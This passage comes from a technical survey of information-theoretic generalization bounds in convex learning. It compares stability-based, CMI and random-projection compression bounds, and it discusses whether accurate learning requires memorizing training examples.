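The argument needs no noise because it compares the positions of the weights rather than their probability distributions. If two runs each return an exact point, and those points are a billionth apart, the KL divergence between their output distributions is infinite, but their losses are almost equal.

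The bound is useful only with small steps and long training. With $L=1$, a ball of radius 1 and the classic choice of $n$ steps of size $1/\sqrt n$, it is at least 4, which is vacuous. The schedule from the previous section, with $n^2$ smaller steps, reduces it to $8/\sqrt n$, or 0.08 for 10,000 examples. That takes 100 million steps. The same bound holds for SGD with randomly drawn examples, where that many steps means 10,000 passes through the data. Bassily and colleagues prove that the term $\eta\sqrt T$ is unavoidable for nonsmooth losses in high dimensions. Hardt and colleagues had shown in 2016 that it disappears for sufficiently smooth convex losses.

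This argument fails for neural networks because their losses are not convex, so gradient steps can push two runs apart. A more basic obstacle is that some networks fit whatever labels they get, as the network of Zhang and colleagues did. For such a network, changing the label of one training image raises the loss on that image with its original label from 0 to 1, so the best possible $\gamma$ is 1.

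### Stability inside an information bound

The Xu–Raginsky bound multiplies the information by a constant that reflects the full range of the loss. *Sample-Conditioned Hypothesis Stability Sharpens Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (Wang and Mao, 2023) replaces this constant with a measure of stability. It still applies the Donsker–Varadhan formula, but to the difference in loss between $W$ and $W^i$, which is small if the algorithm is stable.

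They define several versions of stability. The one for their main CMI bound requires, for every $i$,

$$\mathbb E_{W,W^i}\Big[\sup_z\big|\ell(W,z)-\ell(W^i,z)\big|\Big]\le\gamma,$$

where $z$ ranges only over examples that could have been $Z_i$, given these two weight vectors. Uniform stability takes the worst case over all samples, whereas this quantity averages over the samples that actually occur.

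The information term comes from a new guessing game. A player sees both weight vectors and one of the two swapped examples, and has to decide which weights were trained on it. If $J_i$ is the most that the example can reveal about the answer, for any pair of weight vectors, then

$$|\text{gap}|\le\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{J_i}\le\sqrt{2\log2}\;\gamma\approx1.18\,\gamma.$$

The last step holds because a yes-or-no answer contains at most $\log 2$ nats.

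In the single-position counterexample of Haghifam and colleagues, swapping one example moves GD's weights by at most $\sqrt{2/n}$, so the bound is at most $1.67/\sqrt n$ and vanishes. The player almost always wins because the weights are nonzero at the position of each training example. The information therefore stays near $\log2$, and the whole improvement comes from $\gamma$. Stability alone gives the smaller bound $\sqrt{2/n}$, so including the information term makes the bound 18% larger. Wang and Mao acknowledge that their information terms do not vanish on this problem.

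The combination is more useful when an algorithm is unstable but its output contains little information about the sample. In the example with two opposite data vectors, changing one example can reverse the majority and flip the weights, so uniform stability gives only the constant bound $LD$. The weights still contain at most one bit about the whole sample, so the combined bound is at most $1.18\,LD/\sqrt n$.

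Another of their definitions leads to a theorem that cannot be right as stated. The definition compares the loss of weights $w$ with the average loss of $W^i$ given only $w$. In the single-position problem, a random swap leaves any particular position in place with probability about $1-1/n$, so this average hardly differs from the original loss and the stability constant is of order $1/n$. The weights contain about $\log(2n)$ nats of information about each example, so the theorem would limit the gap to order $\sqrt{\log n}/n$, which is below its true value of about $1/\sqrt n$. The error arises because the averaging discards the connection between the removed example and the new weights. The CMI version avoids this problem by keeping that connection.

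Wang and Mao note that algorithms that fit their training data perfectly tend to be unstable, and they leave SGD to future work. One of their definitions uses the mean squared change in the loss on $Z_i$. For a classifier with no training errors, this equals the test error, which the bound is meant to predict. The main text has no experiments on trained networks.

### Compressing the weights to one number

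Sefidgaran and colleagues do not rely on stability. They replace the weights, in the proof only, with a compressed version that reveals much less about the sample. A random matrix $\Theta$, drawn independently of the data, projects the $d$ weights to $k$ numbers, and added noise blurs those numbers into $\hat W$. The product $\Theta\hat W$ is a weight vector in the original $d$ dimensions, so one can compare its generalization gap with that of $W$. Their theorem is

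$$\text{gap}\le\mathbb E\sqrt{\frac{2\Delta\cdot\text{CMI}(\hat W)}{n}}+\epsilon.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the mean squared difference between the losses of $\Theta\hat W$ on the two members of a pair, and $\text{CMI}(\hat W)$ is the information in the compressed weights, conditional on the pairs and the projection. The distortion $\epsilon$ limits how far the average gap of $W$ can exceed that of $\Theta\hat W$.

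In the hard problem of Attias and colleagues, the loss is $-L\langle w,z\rangle$ and the examples have length at most 1. Take $L=1$ and a ball of radius 1. A single number is then enough:

1. Draw a vector $\theta$ of $d$ independent standard Gaussian numbers and compute $u=\langle\theta,w\rangle$.
2. If $u$ lies outside the interval from $-1$ to 1, replace it with 0. For weights of length 1 this happens about a third of the time.
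3. Add noise that is uniform between $-0.4$ and 0.4. The result is $\hat W$, and the corresponding weight vector is $\theta\hat W$.

The compressed number always lies in an interval of length 2.8, and the noise spreads it evenly over an interval of length 0.8. It therefore contains at most $\log(2.8/0.8)\approx1.25$ nats about the training set, for any $n$ and $d$. The original weights can contain $0.69n$ nats about the same coins.

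It may seem surprising that one random number can stand in for a million weights. The reason is the form of the gap. With $\bar Z$ for the sample mean and $m$ for the true mean, the population loss minus the training loss at any weights is $\langle w,\bar Z-m\rangle$. A random projection preserves inner products on average:

$$\mathbb E_\theta\big[\langle\theta,w\rangle\langle\theta,v\rangle\big]=\langle w,v\rangle.$$

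A single draw of $\theta$ can be far off, but the bound concerns only the average gap, where these errors cancel. The added noise also averages to zero. Only the replacement in step 2 changes the average gap, and $\epsilon$ accounts for that change.

The information term is $4.4/\sqrt n$ and the distortion is $2.6/\sqrt n$. They add up to $7/\sqrt n$, which Sefidgaran and colleagues round up to $8/\sqrt n$. In general the bound is $8L/\sqrt n$ times the radius of the ball, or $4LD/\sqrt n$, where $D$ is the diameter. It holds for every algorithm, distribution and number of weights, while the plain CMI bound stays constant for every algorithm that learns at the best rate.

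### What the linear loss makes easy

The direct argument given earlier for Livni's problem also works here. For $L=1$ and a ball of radius 1, it limits the gap of every algorithm to the average distance between the two means, which is at most $1/\sqrt n$. This limit is an eighth of the new CMI bound, and proving it takes neither a projection nor information theory. The proof of the CMI bound also uses the closeness of the two means to control $\epsilon$, and that term alone is larger than the direct bound.

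The single-position problem has the same linear loss, so all the methods apply to it. For 10,000 examples they give these values:

| Method | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|
| Plain CMI | 2.35 |
| Projection and noise, Sefidgaran and colleagues | 0.08 |
| Stability of GD for general convex losses, Bassily and colleagues | 0.08 |
| Stability with information, Wang and Mao | 0.017 |
| Uniform stability calculated for this loss | 0.014 |
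| Distance between the sample mean and the true mean | 0.010 |
| True gap | 0.010 |

The direct bound is an example of uniform convergence, a guarantee that covers all weights in the domain at once. In convex optimization, uniform convergence generally depends on the dimension, while good algorithms learn at dimension-free rates. Livni asks whether information-theoretic bounds can capture those rates or whether they behave like uniform convergence. Linear losses cannot settle this question, because uniform convergence is dimension-free for them too. For general convex losses, Bassily and colleagues recall that uniform convergence cannot do better than order $\sqrt{d/n}$, although GD with suitable step sizes still reaches $1/\sqrt n$. A dimension-free CMI bound for those losses would be much stronger evidence for the method.

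The result for linear losses shows that not every CMI-type bound fails on these problems. But it gives no new way to predict which algorithms generalize, because the proof uses the same 1.25 nats for all of them. An algorithm that memorizes its data gets the same bound as one that ignores its data.

Adding a term such as $\frac12\|w\|^2$ makes the loss strongly convex but does not change the gap at any given $w$, since the term is the same for training and new examples. The bound therefore stays at $8/\sqrt n$. The minimizer of the training loss is now the sample mean, whose gap is at most $1/n$. The new bound vanishes on this counterexample too, but more slowly than the gap. At 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.08 and the gap is at most 0.0001.

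Sefidgaran and colleagues also treat losses that are a Lipschitz function, not necessarily convex, of one inner product between the weights and features of the example. Because this function can be nonlinear, the projection errors no longer cancel, and keeping them small takes a larger projection dimension $k$. The distortion falls like $1/\sqrt k$, while the information term grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$. Balancing the two gives $k\approx\sqrt n$ and a bound of order $n^{-1/4}$. They expect Rademacher complexity, an older tool, to give the better rate $n^{-1/2}$.

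The marked-coordinate problem does not have this form, because its loss contains a maximum over all the weights. Stability analysis does cover it, and Wang and Mao's bounds inherit that result. Sefidgaran and colleagues note that an earlier bound based on lossy compression gives a rate of $1/n$ for a counterexample of Haghifam and colleagues.

### Training in a random subspace

For iterative training, Sefidgaran and colleagues study networks whose weights can move only within a random $k$-dimensional subspace, fixed before training. With SGLD, each use of an example gives noisy evidence about which member of its pair is in the training set. Their formula measures how much this evidence adds to what can be inferred from the current weights and the earlier evidence, much like the test of Haghifam, Negrea and colleagues. Plain SGD adds no noise, so a second theorem adds virtual noise of standard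 deviation $\nu$ at each step and includes a term in the bound for the resulting change in loss.

If every gradient step shrinks the distance between any two weight vectors by a factor $\alpha<1$, that term stays finite over long runs, at about $2L\sqrt k\,\nu/(1-\alpha)$. With $k=100$, $L=1$ and $\alpha=0.99$, keeping it to 0.1 requires $\nu=0.00005$. Suppose training uses steps of 0.01 and minibatches of 100, and the gradients of the two candidates differ by 0.2. Each use of an example then reveals about 0.02 nats of information, and after 20 passes the bound is about 1.0, which is vacuous for a loss between 0 and 1. This calculation omits a factor for forgetting, which is usually close to 1 when the noise is this small.

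The contraction condition is known to hold for smooth, strongly convex losses, and neural networks generally violate it. Sefidgaran and colleagues report no numerical values for trained networks, so it is unknown whether compression gives useful bounds for them.

### Is memorization necessary?

Attias and colleagues call a training example memorized if their adversary can recognize it. Under this definition, they conclude that accurate learning requires memorization on some convex problems.

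Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in $\ell_p$ Stochastic Convex Optimization*, worked out when this happens. They compare ordinary algorithms with differentially private ones, whose output distribution hardly changes when one example changes, so that no adversary can recognize even a single example reliably. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the best private algorithms have an excess loss of

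$$\frac1{\sqrt n}+\frac{\sqrt d}{n}$$

with the usual Euclidean distance. On a suitably hard problem, any algorithm that is more accurate than this by a logarithmic factor, with excess loss $\alpha$, leaves on the order of $1/\alpha^2$ examples recognizable. That is also the order of the number of examples needed to reach $\alpha$.

With 10,000 examples and 10,000 weights, both terms are 0.01, and a private algorithm can learn about as well as any other. With a million weights, the second term is 0.1, and an algorithm that gets much closer to 0.01 has to memorize. Memorization is therefore necessary only when there are many more weights than examples. How much is needed also depends on the type of problem. For classification with finite VC dimension $v$, Voitovych and colleagues show that memorizing at most about $v\log^2n$ examples is enough, even for some classes that no private algorithm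 can learn.

Sefidgaran and colleagues reply that memorization is not necessary for good generalization. For any algorithm on the linear problem, they construct a compressed version whose average generalization gap differs by at most order $n^{-r}$, for any chosen $r>0$. The compressed version uses $k=500\,r\log n$ dimensions. An adversary who knows the projection can then recognize only a vanishing fraction of the sample, unless it is at least as likely to make a false accusation as to succeed. For $r=1/2$ and a million examples, the compressed weights contain at most 4,600 nats about the coins, or 0.7% of the maximum. With 10,000 examples the limit is 44%, so the guarantee is strong only for large samples.

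Sefidgaran and colleagues explain that this is consistent with the earlier theorem because the compressed weights lie outside the ball. Mapping $k$ numbers back to $d$ dimensions makes the weight vector about $\sqrt{d/k}$ times as long. For $n=10{,}000$ examples and $d=n^2\log n$, where the lower bound applies, this factor is about 600.

With a linear loss, such long weights can still have almost the same population loss as the original ones, since the projection preserves inner products on average. But shrinking them back into the ball would leave only about 1/600 of their advantage over zero weights. With the squared distance $\|w-z\|^2$, their population loss would be about 400,000, although no weights inside the ball have a loss above 4. The generalization gap would hardly change, because the squared length of the weights cancels when the training loss is subtracted. An algorithm can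 achieve a small gap without memorization by ignoring the data, but the claim of Attias and colleagues concerns algorithms that also learn well. They state that their lower bound on CMI can be extended to algorithms that may leave the domain, which suggests that avoiding the bound depends on using a loss that does not penalize long weights.

Another theorem by Sefidgaran and colleagues does keep the population loss within order $n^{-r}$ of the original, for $r<1/2$. Its projection has $n^{2r}$ dimensions and depends on the data distribution, which a real learner does not know. The compressed weights can contain on the order of $n^{2r}$ nats of information, which matches the trade-off between accuracy and CMI that Attias and colleagues proved. Random subsampling achieves the same trade-off without leaving the ball or knowing the distribution.
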